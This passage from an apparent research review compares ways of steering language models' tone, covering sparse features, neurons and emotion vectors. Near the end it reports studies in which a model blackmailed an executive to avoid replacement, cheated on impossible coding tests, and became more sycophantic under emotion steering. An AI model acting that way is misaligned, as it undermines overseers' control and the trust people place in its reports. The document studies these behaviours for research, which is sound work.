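If amplifying a feature raises the probability of "hair" from almost zero to 0.8 and makes it the most likely token, the score is about 0.8. The test takes one pass through the model for each feature and needs no examples of the concept. High scores occur mostly in the last third of the model's layers.

On the larger Gemma, Arad and colleagues found that using only SAE features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised results from 0.293 to 0.546 at one AxBench layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at the other, gains of 86% and 21%. The improvement looks threefold when compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues reported for SAE features, but Arad and colleagues got higher results than those even without the filter, perhaps because they drew different requests or because the judge is unstable. The filtered features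 scored well above the difference of means, which Wu and colleagues had at 0.322 and 0.158, but far below prompting, at about 1.07.

The filtered scores cover only the concepts whose features passed the filter. If the shop's "warm" feature fails, the method offers no replacement, but the shop can write a prompt or a set of examples for any concept it can describe.

Jørgensen and Hansen replace the labels as well. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, including cooking, law and sports, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of each post's tokens that activated it and checked how well a high share predicted each tag. After dropping rare tags and features with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches from each forum. They then steered Gemma-2-9B with each feature at 20 strengths and chose the best strength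 for that feature by cross-validation on 20 requests. They say this differs from AxBench, which they describe as using one strength for all features. But Wu and colleagues report choosing a strength for each concept, so the main difference may be that Jørgensen and Hansen used more requests to choose it.

Features from several forums scored about as high as LoRA had in Wu and colleagues' report. The comparison is generous to the features because Jørgensen and Hansen used LoRA's old score. Prompts also scored higher with the new labels, probably because a tag like "baseball" is easier to work into a reply than many Neuronpedia labels, and LoRA might have improved for the same reason.

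Better labels account for only part of the improvement, since the selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels. Selecting features without the output score made only a modest difference, so features that closely match human tags seem to steer fairly well anyway. The same procedure did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

Prompting still scored higher overall, but the gap mostly disappeared on the concept rating alone. The features could introduce the topic about as well as a prompt, so they must have lost most of their points on fluency and on answering the request. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production. They also suggest that prompting may be an unfair baseline, because developers trained the model to follow instructions. That concern matters to someone studying how models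 represent concepts, but the same training is a good reason for a company choosing a tool to use prompts.

The judge made mistakes too. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with a "Spain" feature, Gemma wrote a code comment in Spanish, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students rated some replies more generously than the judge did, but Jørgensen and Hansen saw no clear bias towards either method.

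### Steering with several features

A replication of the Golden Gate demo used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the Eiffel Tower in place of the bridge. The best strength for a single feature was about twice its highest natural value, well below the five to ten times that had worked in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the usable range was narrow. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" as though it were a large metal structure, and at 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and mentioned the tower at 11.

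Across 400 requests, the single feature averaged 0.44 on the AxBench scale and a plain instruction to mention the tower averaged 1.67. A different model judged these replies, so the scores aren't comparable with those in the table. The feature's average ratings were 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. A reply with those ratings would score 1.00. The actual average was less than half that because some replies were fluent but left out the tower, while others mentioned it but were incoherent. Clamping worked better than adding a fixed amount, the reverse of what Wu and colleagues found on Gemma.

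One remedy is to turn up several features for the same concept, since an SAE often splits a concept across many features. The replication tried this with eight Eiffel Tower features from four layers, using an automated search to set their strengths. Fluency and instruction-following improved, but mentions of the tower fell slightly and the overall score rose only marginally. The features may have been redundant, or the search may have missed the best combination because the scores were very noisy.

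Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, got better results from combining features, and used far more of them. They ranked features by how differently they behaved on positive and negative examples, then added up the directions of the top ones, each weighted by its average strength. When the goal was to make text less toxic, the dense average succeeded 67.9% of the time on Llama-2-7B and 70.8% on Gemma-2-2B. Sets of features chosen by four existing ranking methods succeeded 72.3–80.8% of the time on Llama and 71.3–73.8% on Gemma. The sets also did better on sentiment. On questions where the prompt conflicts with what the model has learned, the dense average was narrowly ahead on Gemma. Both models were base models without chat training, and the comparison didn't include prompting.

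As Liu and colleagues increased the number of features from 100 to 1,500, success rose quickly, then levelled off or fell. Some sets that combined the top 50 features with 50 drawn at random from slightly lower in the ranking beat the original top 100. Their method, which adds features whose directions closely resemble those of the leading ones, brought gains of up to about 4.5 percentage points, but often less than one.

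The sum of a hundred or more weighted features is a single fixed vector, much like a dense direction. The operator can still read each feature's label, but checking a hundred labels and guessing their joint effect is much harder than turning up one feature called "warm".

### From topics to tone

These results are weaker evidence about sentiment, intent and discourse than the size of the benchmark suggests. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor SAE results partly to Neuronpedia's labels, which they warn lean towards "token-level concepts" and miss more abstract ones. Jørgensen and Hansen's tags are nearly all topics. In both cases the judge checks whether something such as baseball or China appears in the reply. But a reply can be warm without mentioning warmth, and a clarifying question can be about any topic.

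AxBench can also give high scores to replies that a shop's customers wouldn't want. In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, a user asks for the French for "good evening". With an "alcohol" feature turned up, Gemma correctly answers "Bonsoir" and then advises the user to drink responsibly, which scores 1.5 out of 2. Steering towards an unrelated topic almost inevitably pulls the model away from the request, but changing its tone doesn't have to, so sparse features might lose fewer points on tone. Prompts might gain as well, since "reply warmly" is easier to follow gracefully than "always mention alcohol".

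The filter that Arad and colleagues propose could work poorly for tone. It favors features that push one token to the top. A feature that made a reply warmer by slightly raising hundreds of different words might score close to zero and be discarded. For dialogue, generating whole replies with each candidate feature and rating their tone directly would be safer.

AxBench shows that a prompt is the baseline to beat for a single reply. Wu and colleagues generated at most 128 tokens in response to one request, so they didn't test how a prompt's influence fades over a long conversation. They also note that users can sometimes get around prompts with jailbreaks (messages written to defeat a model's instructions) and that a prompt gives no insight into how the model works.

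### Neurons without an SAE

The third option is to steer with the model's own neurons, if they are as interpretable as work from late 2026 suggests. Cammarata argues that the tangled neurons in an early image model, which were part of why the field began looking for learned features, came largely from the model's architecture and from weak tools for studying it. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the image model's last layer were easy to interpret. For language models, he offers the general claim as a working hypothesis.

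Steering needs a direction and a strength, and a neuron already has both. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its current activation. An SAE feature has the same form, but the neuron's direction comes from the model's own weights, so it requires no dictionary training and introduces no reconstruction error.

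This way of looking at neurons also makes some of the confusing ones easier to understand. In the first part of their work, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds "John". Its automated description, based on when it activates, doesn't mention the name. The description would have misled someone choosing a neuron to steer with, for the same reason that SAE labels mislead.

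In Part 2, Shone and Dunlap choose neurons by both what activates them and what they add to the output. They report that these neurons steer open models about as well as trained methods do. The neurons are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with SAE features in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* by looking for circuits, small sets of units that carry out a particular task. They estimated how much each unit contributed to the answer, kept the top ones, and replaced the others with their average values. A circuit was faithful if the model still preferred the right answer as strongly as before. For choosing between verb forms such as "is" and "are", about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B nearly reproduced the full model's preference, and the neuron circuits were as compact as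 those made of SAE features. Earlier comparisons had favored SAEs partly because researchers measured the combined output of a layer's neurons instead of the individual activations. Using the individual activations made the neuron circuits about a hundred times smaller.

Arora and colleagues also used what they found to steer the model. They gave it 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and changed the activation of a single neuron associated with naming capitals. In most cases, this switched the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". When they suppressed a small group of "Texas" neurons, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. These edits were precise and needed no SAE, but they concern facts with one right answer, while a warm reply can take many forms.

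The number of neurons an operator would have to deal with is disputed. Tigges and colleagues kept only the most active 320 of 4,096 neurons in the parts of a Qwen model that they tested, and its prediction error rose by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. The share of neurons needed for each token fell with model size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold because larger models have so many more neurons. Even if each neuron has a clear role, there may be too many for anyone to follow.

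That could be a problem for something as diffuse as warmth. Even for single facts, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model answer wrongly usually requires changing many neurons. It is also unclear how far the results extend to the commercial models that many dialogue agents run on. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another LessWrong writer, testingthewaters (2026), points out that outsiders can't check this while the architectures are secret, but thinks it reasonable to expect at least some of the work to carry over.

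## Controlling the sentiment and emotion of replies

The most direct evidence on tone comes from three studies that each used both sparse features and dense directions to change sentiment or emotion on the same task. They cover film reviews, short texts written by chat models, and synthetic speech. Sparse features usually did better, but often only slightly, and the largest difference may be due more to training than to sparsity.

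### Turning negative reviews positive

In *SAE-SSV*, He, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave language models a negative film review to continue and tried to make the continuation positive. Their method learns a steering vector from labelled examples, as dense methods do, but the vector can change only a small set of sparse features.

To choose the features, they had GPT-4o-mini write 10,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. They ran the reviews through the model, encoded the activations with a publicly available SAE, and scored every feature by its F-statistic:

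F = (variance between the two groups) / (variance within the groups)

Suppose one feature has strengths of 2, 3 and 4 on three positive reviews and 0, 1 and 2 on three negative ones. Another has strengths of 0, 3 and 6 on the positive reviews and 0, 0 and 3 on the negative ones. Both average 3 on positive reviews and 1 on negative ones, but by the usual formula the first scores 6 and the second scores 1, because the second varies more within each group. The method keeps the 128 highest-scoring features, out of about 16,000 for the Gemma models and 32,000 for Llama.

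Next, the method trains 50 probes to tell positive reviews from negative ones, each on a different random sample of the reviews and using only those 128 features. Averaging the probes' weights gives a ranking that depends less on any one sample. The F-statistic fixes the set of 128 before any probe is trained, so extra probes can only steady the order within it. He, Jin and colleagues were therefore bound to find the same 128 features however many probes they trained, though they present this as a sign of stability. The method then keeps the number of top-ranked features that best separates positive from negative reviews.

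The last step is to optimise a vector v that is zero for all other features. It starts as the difference between the average feature strengths of positive reviews, μ⁺, and of negative reviews, μ⁻, scaled to length 1. For a negative review with feature strengths z, training adjusts v to reduce

loss = ‖z + v − μ⁺‖² − ‖z + v − μ⁻‖² + (fluency loss) + (size penalty)

The first two terms pull the edited strengths towards the positive average and push them away from the negative one. The fluency loss rises when the edit makes the model's text less natural. Multiplying out the squares shows that the first two terms equal −2(z + v)·(μ⁺ − μ⁻) plus a constant, so they only reward making v longer in its initial direction. Any better direction that training finds must come from the other two terms, mainly the fluency loss, since the size penalty has a weight of just 0.01.

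An experiment on Llama fits this reading. Without steering, 12.3% of continuations were positive, and the starting vector raised this only to 13.7%. Training the vector without the fluency loss raised the positive share to 28.6%, but 43.3% of the outputs were incoherent, repetitive or irrelevant. Full training raised it to 63.2%, with 13.3% of outputs showing these faults. The vector's length may explain part of the gain, because the starting vector has length 1 while the trained one has a weight of −6.76 on a single feature.

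The table gives success rates for turning negative sentiment positive. GPT-4o-mini judged the outputs and counted one as a success only if it was positive, stayed on the subject and did more than repeat a phrase.

| Method | What it does | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-SSV | Optimises a vector over a few sparse features | 63.2% | 52.8% | 48.5% |
| CAA | Adds the difference of means | 45.6% | 39.6% | 42.3% |
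| ITI | Shifts attention heads along directions found by probes | 41.1% | 41.2% | 41.2% |
| Top PC | Uses the direction along which activations vary most | 28.4% | 23.8% | 21.4% |
| RePe | Uses the main directions of difference between the two classes | 24.7% | 27.2% | 19.7% |

SAE-SSV beat the best dense method by 17.6 percentage points on Llama, 11.6 on the smaller Gemma and 6.2 on the larger one. It also slightly increased vocabulary variety, which every dense method reduced.

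However, SAE-SSV trains its vector partly on the fluency of the output, and the four dense methods don't. The ablation suggests that this training accounts for most of the method's effect. Testing whether sparsity helps would require optimising a dense vector with the same loss. The result is hard to predict, since dense methods trained on output had very uneven results in AxBench.

Only some of the features have labels clearly related to sentiment. On Llama, the two with the largest weights are labelled as negative sentiment towards film characters and criticism of performance or quality, but the top ten also include features labelled as punctuation and legal injunctions. On the larger Gemma, the top ten include features labelled as medical research and user-interface code. The vector seems fairly specific to the reviews it came from. On Rotten Tomatoes, a different set of film reviews,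 it raised the success rate from 20.2% to 37.8%, but also raised disordered outputs from 16.7% to 28.7%.

All three were base models, without chat training, and they were writing reviews rather than replies. This matters for the shop because a warm agent should be kind to a customer who complains about a late parcel. A vector that turns complaints into praise could easily make the agent enthusiastic about the delivery instead.

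### Six emotions in two chat models

The master's thesis *Explaining and Steering Large Language Model Behavior via Sparse Autoencoders* (Gerlach, 2026) uses a setup closer to a dialogue agent. It steers the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B towards anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise as they respond to 19 requests, such as "Write a letter to your parents."

Both the sparse and the dense directions come from about 5,000 Reddit comments that people had labelled by emotion. For the sparse version, Gerlach encodes the activation at the end of each comment and ranks the features by

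score = (m⁺ − m⁻)/m⁺ × f

Here m⁺ is the feature's average strength on comments with the target emotion, m⁻ is its average strength on the others, and f is the share of target comments that activate it. For example, if a feature averages 2 on joyful comments and 0.5 on the rest, and 40% of the joyful comments activate it, its score is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3.

For each of the top 50 features, Gerlach lists the five tokens that its direction promotes most. GPT-5.2 then picks a small set of features whose tokens fit the emotion and don't duplicate each other. Gerlach scales the weighted sum of these features' directions to length 1 and adds a multiple of this steering vector at one late layer.

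Arad and colleagues found that a feature can detect a concept without producing it, and checking which tokens a feature promotes addresses this problem. The strength of the promotion also seems to matter. Gerlach compared two features that both looked relevant to joy. One weakly promoted words like "appreciated", and turning it up made a story ungrammatical before it became joyful. The other promoted words like "celebration" about five times as strongly, and turning it up produced a coherent story about a village's victory.

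A classifier rated each reply from 0 to 1 for the target emotion, and a language model rated its fluency. Gerlach rescaled the fluency rating to the same range. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, as in AxBench, so a low rating for either pulls it down. Gerlach tried 20 steering strengths and reported two scores for each method: a tuned score, which uses the best strength for each case, chosen after seeing the results, and a fixed score, which uses the single strength that worked best overall.

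| Method | Llama, tuned | Llama, fixed | Gemma, tuned | Gemma, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse features, one layer | 0.653 | 0.570 | 0.702 | 0.624 |
| Difference of means, all layers | 0.638 | 0.602 | 0.688 | 0.672 |
| Difference of means, one layer | 0.475 | 0.429 | 0.606 | 0.549 |

At the same single layer, sparse features clearly beat the dense direction on both models, whether or not Gerlach tuned the strength. Adding dense directions at every layer nearly closed the gap when the strength was tuned, losing by about 0.015. When the strength was fixed, the all-layer method beat sparse features by 0.032 on Llama and 0.048 on Gemma.

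The comparison at a fixed strength is more relevant to the shop, which can't try 20 strengths on every message and keep the best reply. Picking the best of 20 attempts also favors a method whose results vary a lot, because more of its best score is due to luck. The sparse vectors were more sensitive to strength, and in Gerlach's sample replies from Gemma the strength ranged from about 258 for joy to 516 for fear. But no one tested sparse features at every layer, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference comes from the kind of direction and how much from the number of layers.

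Some of the high emotion scores are also doubtful evidence of tone. With fear turned up, Gemma wrote an affectionate letter to its parents, but it mentioned "scary heights" and "anxieties" and scored 0.98 for fear. A scene about a mentor described a café "buzzing with the surprise of a Tuesday afternoon rush" and scored 0.96 for surprise. The method selects features by the emotion words they promote, and the classifier may give high scores for those same words. That would favor sparse features over dense directions even if a reader found both replies equally emotional.

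### Removing food from good cheer

Inspection was more clearly useful in Gerlach's last experiment. A dense direction for positive sentiment, built from Yelp restaurant reviews, promoted "delicious" and "tasty" along with "excellent". When Gerlach used it to steer Gemma, the letter to the parents thanked them for "delicious home cooked meals". A shop that built a cheerful direction from old reviews could have the same problem.

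For the sparse version, Gerlach told GPT-5.2 to reject any feature whose tokens concerned food or restaurants. The resulting vector's top tokens contained no food words, and the letter no longer mentioned meals. But the vector now gave heavy weight to "recommend" and related words in several languages. Gemma's reply about what makes life meaningful still sounded like a review and included the remark that everyone's definition of "highly recommend" is different.

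That reply also offered some "great ingredients" for a good life, so Gerlach checked whether the steering was responsible. Given the reply up to that point, the unsteered model assigned "ingredients" a probability of 0.756, and steering reduced it to 0.246. The vector therefore didn't directly promote that word, but it may have prompted the metaphor indirectly, because the steered model had written the preceding words. Gerlach treats the experiment as illustrative, since it consists of a few sample replies. A better-balanced dataset might also have fixed the dense direction without an SAE.

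### Neutral or strongly emotional, with little between

Graded control would let an operator make replies slightly, fairly or very warm. Gerlach's average scores rise as the steering gets stronger, but this is weak evidence of graded control because the rise comes mainly from more replies switching from neutral to strongly emotional. Most of the individual scores from Gemma are close to 0 or close to 1, and few are in the middle.

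Suppose every reply gets an emotion score of either 0.02 or 0.98. If three out of ten replies score 0.98, the average is 0.31. If a stronger edit raises that to seven out of ten, the average is 0.69. A graph of the averages would show a smooth rise, although no reply was mildly or moderately emotional.

If the "warm" control works like this, setting it halfway would give some customers an effusive reply and others a cold one. A test of graded control would therefore need to measure the spread of the ratings as well as their average.

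The flipping may partly come from the classifier, which could jump to a high score once it detects clear emotion. Gerlach thinks the classifier isn't the whole explanation, because the texts themselves also tended to be either plainly emotional or largely neutral. A plausible reason is that each word the model writes becomes part of its input, so once the edit has produced one joyful word, the rest of the reply is likely to be joyful too. Dense directions showed the same pattern, so flipping is not a reason to prefer either method.

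It's less clear whether a given customer message has a predictable strength at which the reply becomes emotional. Gerlach's plot combines six emotions and 19 requests, and each combination might change at its own strength. An operator could then at least predict which messages would get an emotional reply, but not if the same message sometimes gets one and sometimes doesn't at the same strength. Generating many replies to one message at each strength would tell these cases apart.

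Other studies report smoother control, but mostly as averages. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, had 190 people rate replies to the 19 requests that Gerlach later reused. They steered a version of Llama 3 with dense directions at every layer. On a scale from 0 to 7, average perceived disgust rose from 0.75 without steering to 4.86 at the highest strength, and fear rose from 0.85 to 4.80. Anger and sadness increased less, joy peaked just before the highest strength, and surprise didn't increase. The average of 4.86 doesn't show whether every reply sounded fairly disgusted or some sounded extremely disgusted and others didn't.

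*Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) also finds that emotional intensity rises with steering strength in three models, using 80 scenarios for each emotion. GPT-4o rated the intensity from 0 to 100. This scale could reveal replies of intermediate intensity, but only if the results include the distribution of individual ratings.

Based on examples, He, Jin and colleagues describe the shift in meaning under SAE-SSV as roughly linear in steering strength. In one example, the lowest strength produced a review that praised the film's plot and then complained about its music, a medium strength produced a favorable review, and the highest produced one that called the film "a cinematic masterpiece". The lowest-strength review combines strong praise with strong criticism, which isn't the same as mild praise. Similarly, a shop agent that was kind in one sentence and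 curt in the next would not come across as moderately warm.

### Emotion in synthetic speech

Speech allows a cleaner test, because a system can change its tone of voice without changing the words. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* trained an SAE with 4,096 features on a speech system that uses a language model to plan the audio. To find features for anger, it generated angry and neutral versions of the same sentences in the same voice, then ranked the features by how much more often they appeared in the angry versions. The top six appeared in every angry version and no neutral one.

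Happiness responded steadily to one feature, but anger and sadness worked better with three or six, so the main tests used six for each emotion. The three sets had no features in common, but this is weak evidence of separation because the cutoff for each set was a choice, and the study reports that other cutoffs might reveal some overlap. With a larger dictionary of 10,240 features, the SAE reconstructed activations more accurately, but each emotion split into more features that were harder to interpret.

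Some features had simple acoustic effects. Turning up one raised the average pitch by 23 Hz and made the voice louder without significantly changing the recording's length. A text-based agent has no separate acoustic channel, so it has to express warmth through its choice of words.

At ordinary strengths, the sparse features did only slightly better than a dense difference of means. On an automatic measure of similarity to real emotional speech, the sparse features scored 0.912 for anger, 0.885 for happiness and 0.880 for sadness, while the difference of means scored 0.910, 0.879 and 0.876. Twenty listeners gave the sparse features an average of 3.22 out of 5 for emotional accuracy, compared with 3.10 for the difference of means. The automatic measure doesn't distinguish very well between deliberately and randomly chosen features. Six random features scored 0.892 for anger, close to the deliberately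 chosen ones, although listeners rated the random features at only 1.82 overall.

Strong steering produced a clearer difference. When a speech recogniser transcribed the recordings, it got 2.86% of the words wrong with the dense direction and 0.57% with sparse features. The dense direction made the system drop 2.05% of the words on average, and almost 15% in the worst case, while sparse steering dropped none. These results are good evidence that sparse features can have fewer side effects, at least in speech and at high strength. At ordinary strengths, sparse steering caused fewer word errors when adding happiness or sadness, but more when adding anger or removing either anger or happiness.

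The smooth control the study reports is also an average, so it doesn't rule out flipping. Still, pitch and loudness can vary slightly without changing any words, so a voice may be easier to adjust by degrees than a written reply.

### How many features an emotion occupies

Managing an agent's mood may take more than a small set of controls. Studies of text models report many more than six features per emotion, partly because they count different things.

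Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, counted every feature activated by words associated with an emotion, such as "joyful" and "joyous" for joy. Using up to ten words for each of 26 emotions, they found 8,249 features for English in one Gemma SAE, about half its dictionary. That is an average of at least 317 features per emotion, and more if emotions share features. Many of these features presumably represent other properties of the words, since the method is deliberately overinclusive.

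Gerlach counted a feature as relevant only if GPT-5.2 judged that the tokens it promotes fit the emotion. In a Gemma SAE with 131,072 features, the best single ranking method found an average of 27.8 relevant features per emotion. Combining all the ranking methods raised the average to 49.5, so the best method alone missed almost half of these features. Relevant features appeared at a fairly steady rate throughout the top 50, with no obvious cutoff.

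Steering can take far fewer features than either count, as happiness in speech shows. The number needed also depends on the size of the SAE's dictionary. An operator who finds a feature labelled "warm" can therefore expect to find others, and turning up only one may produce a particular kind of warmth, such as gratitude or celebration.

Emotions also overlap in text models. Wu, Wang and colleagues mapped thousands of emotion words by the features each word activated, using the emotion labels to help build the map. Related emotions lay close together with blurred boundaries, and their positions reflected how pleasant and how intense each emotion was. Anger, anxiety and fear tended to group together, so an edit for one could easily bring in some of another, although similar activations don't prove that it would.

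### Prompts, human readers and real conversations

Neither SAE-SSV nor Gerlach's emotion experiments compared steering with asking the model for the emotion. The speech study compared its system with others that follow written instructions, but not with the same system following a written instruction. The missing test would be easy to run with the prompt that *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) used in its tests of the same six emotions. That prompt tells the model to respond as if it felt the emotion and to express it clearly. On AxBench, Gerlach's sparse features scored 0.351, about a third of the published score for prompting.

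Diallo and colleagues argue that activation steering still has an advantage over prompting, because a prompt has no single number that controls intensity. That argument is weaker if the number mostly controls how often replies flip to being emotional, rather than how emotional they are. In that case, an instruction such as "be slightly warmer than usual" might give better graded control, but none of these comparisons tested one.

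Human judgment matters more for emotion than for topics, and classifiers can make large mistakes. In Diallo and colleagues' experiment, the average human rating of anger rose from 0.91 to 3.10 out of 7 as steering increased. The anger score from an automatic classifier of the same general kind as Gerlach's rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale, while its disgust score rose from 0.2 to just over 0.5. Researchers relying on that classifier would have concluded that steering towards anger mostly failed. SAE-SSV relied mainly on an AI judge, and Gerlach had no panel of human raters.

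None of these tests required the agent to respond to someone else's feelings in a conversation. The closest was one of the 19 requests, which asked the model to comment on a customer's review of a business but didn't include the review. With the dense direction for disgust, Gemma asked for the review and then invented one about rude staff and cold food. With the sparse features, it asked for the review and offered to summarise it or analyse its tone. The classifier gave the first reply 0.98 and the second 0.02. Gerlach's combined score doesn't measure whether a reply does what the user needs.

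## What else changes when an agent's emotion is changed

Gerlach's disgust edit led Gemma to invent a review, so it changed the content of the reply as well as its tone. Similarly, an agent that a shop has made warmer might promise refunds that the shop doesn't offer, or agree with a customer who wrongly insists that a parcel is lost. Several studies from 2026 find that changing a model's emotion or warmth affects its choices, honesty and accuracy, although most of them didn't use sparse features.

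### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Their emotion vectors are dense directions. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write short stories in which a character feels each one. With 12 stories on each of 100 topics, that made 1,200 stories per emotion. They averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear, and then computed

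v = (mean activation of stories about one emotion) − (mean activation across all the emotions)

Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average of many emotions rather than of neutral text, so the vector for joy should capture what distinguishes joy from anger or pride and leave out what all emotional stories share. They also ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the main directions along which its activations varied, and removed these directions from the vectors. This guards against confounds like the restaurant food in Gerlach's cheerful direction, though they think some confounds probably remain.

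The vectors respond to the meaning of a situation, not just to emotional words. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg but kept the user's stated mood the same, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers.

That example raises the question of whose emotion a vector represents. To separate the user's emotion from the agent's, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages that call for a reply in a different mood from the user's, such as one from a user who is cheerfully ignoring chest pains. They compared activations at the end of each message with those at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The "loving" vector's activation rose between these two points in every case. Emotion readings at the colon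 had a correlation of 0.87 with readings over the first 20 tokens of the model's reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. Eight messages are a small sample, but the result suggests that operators can predict an agent's tone better from activations at the colon than from those at the end of the user's message.

The vectors represent the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming words, not a lasting mood. If Claude writes a story, they follow the character's emotions, and may return to Claude's own when the story ends. Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent activity that represented the assistant's emotional state, though the model can work it out from earlier tokens.

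Steering at every token also changes how the model represents the customer's words. Turning up "calm" throughout the parcel exchange could make the reply calmer, but it could also weaken the model's representation of the customer's anger. The agent might then respond badly because it had misread the complaint.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions", meaning that the model behaves somewhat as a person with the emotion would and that internal representations of the emotion help cause that behavior. They stress that this doesn't imply the model has any subjective experience, and that the mechanisms may be quite different from those in people.

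### Preferences, blackmail and cheating

To test whether the vectors affect choices, the researchers wrote 64 activities and asked Claude which it preferred in every pair, in both orders. They converted the answers into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. They then added an emotion vector to the tokens describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model were equally likely to choose either of two activities, adding "blissful" to one would make the model choose it about 77% of the time, and adding "hostile" would reduce that to about 15%.

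These effects are large, but the edit applied to the description of an activity, not to the moment of choosing. It is closer to making a task look blissful than to putting the agent in a blissful mood. For a shop's agent, preferring pleasant-looking tasks is a different problem from making worse decisions when cheerful.

The tests of misconduct come closer to the second case. In one, Claude plays an email assistant at a fictional company and learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), an early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail 22% of the time across a set of such scenarios, while the released version rarely does. Steering the early version with the "desperate" vector increased the rate, and steering with "calm" reduced it.

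Other emotions had less obvious effects. A moderate increase in "angry" made blackmail more common, but a large one led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Turning down "nervous" also increased blackmail, perhaps because it removed some hesitation. Reducing an unpleasant emotion can therefore make an agent's conduct worse, even though an operator might reasonably expect it to help.

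Anthropic found a similar pattern in coding tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. Turning up the "desperate" vector made the model more likely to cheat by writing code that passed the tests without solving the general problem, and turning up the "calm" vector made it less likely. Turning "calm" down often produced text with outbursts in capital letters. Turning "desperate" up increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the reasoning looked composed, so a team that rated only the output's tone could miss the increase in cheating. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the emotion vectors also influence sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

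Replications in smaller models give weaker support. *Gemotions*, an informal replication on Gemma 4 31B, found a blackmail rate of 86% without steering, 89% with desperation added, 82% with calm added and 91% with calm subtracted. All three changes are in the expected direction. However, the high starting rate left little room for an increase, and differences of three to five points could be due to chance unless each rate comes from many runs.

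Usman (2026), in *Under Pressure*, put emotional pressure into prompts instead. After a small Qwen model attempted an impossible coding task, it received one of eight follow-up messages. None of the 20 replies to a calm message showed signs of a shortcut, while 11 of the 20 replies to a message about pressure to ship did. But the shipping message also told the model that a narrow shortcut was acceptable, and the scoring counted phrases such as "narrow shortcut", so a reply could count by repeating the prompt. An urgent message about a system failure, which didn't call shortcuts acceptable, produced only three such replies. Permission to take a shortcut may have mattered more than pressure.

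Usman also steered with a dense direction for pressure. This raised the probability of choosing a shortcut from 51.8% to 58.7% in a model with 2 billion parameters, but lowered it from 15.8% to 11.8% in one with 0.8 billion. The test had only four prompts, so the reversal may be noise, but it is a reason not to assume that changing an emotion will affect behavior the same way in another model.

### Changing emotion with sparse features

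*How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* provides the main test of sparse features, using a method called E-STEER. The method uses three scales from psychology instead of named emotions, each running from −10 to 10. Valence is how pleasant an emotion is, arousal is how intense it is, and dominance is the sense of being in control. For example, fear and anger are both unpleasant and intense, but anger usually involves more dominance.

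To find features for each scale, the researchers gave the model pairs of prompts with the same task and different emotional labels. They took the 50 features whose strengths differed most within the pairs, and kept those that behaved consistently across several pairs. They then steered in three steps, where x is the activation, z is its list of feature strengths, u is a direction of length 1 covering the chosen features, and δ is the setting on the scale:

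d = decode(z + δu) − decode(z)

d̃ = (d / ‖d‖) × ‖x‖ × (δ / δmax)

x′ = x + α(d̃ for valence + d̃ for arousal + d̃ for dominance)

The first step finds the direction in which the activation moves when the chosen features increase. The second makes the size of the edit proportional to the length of the activation, because an edit of fixed size can ruin the output on one task and have no effect on another. The third adds the edits for all three scales, with α setting the overall strength.

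Suppose x = (3, 4), which has length 5, and the valence features point along (0, 1). With δ = 3, δmax = 10, α = 1 and the other two scales at zero, the edit is (0, 1.5) and the result is (3, 5.5). The formula seems to have a sign error for negative settings. With δ = −3, d points along (0, −1), but multiplying by −3/10 reverses it, so the result is still (3, 5.5). The study reports different results for positive and negative settings, so its code presumably handles the sign correctly.

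The decoder is linear, so z cancels out of the first step. E-STEER therefore works much like a dense method once the SAE has supplied the direction.

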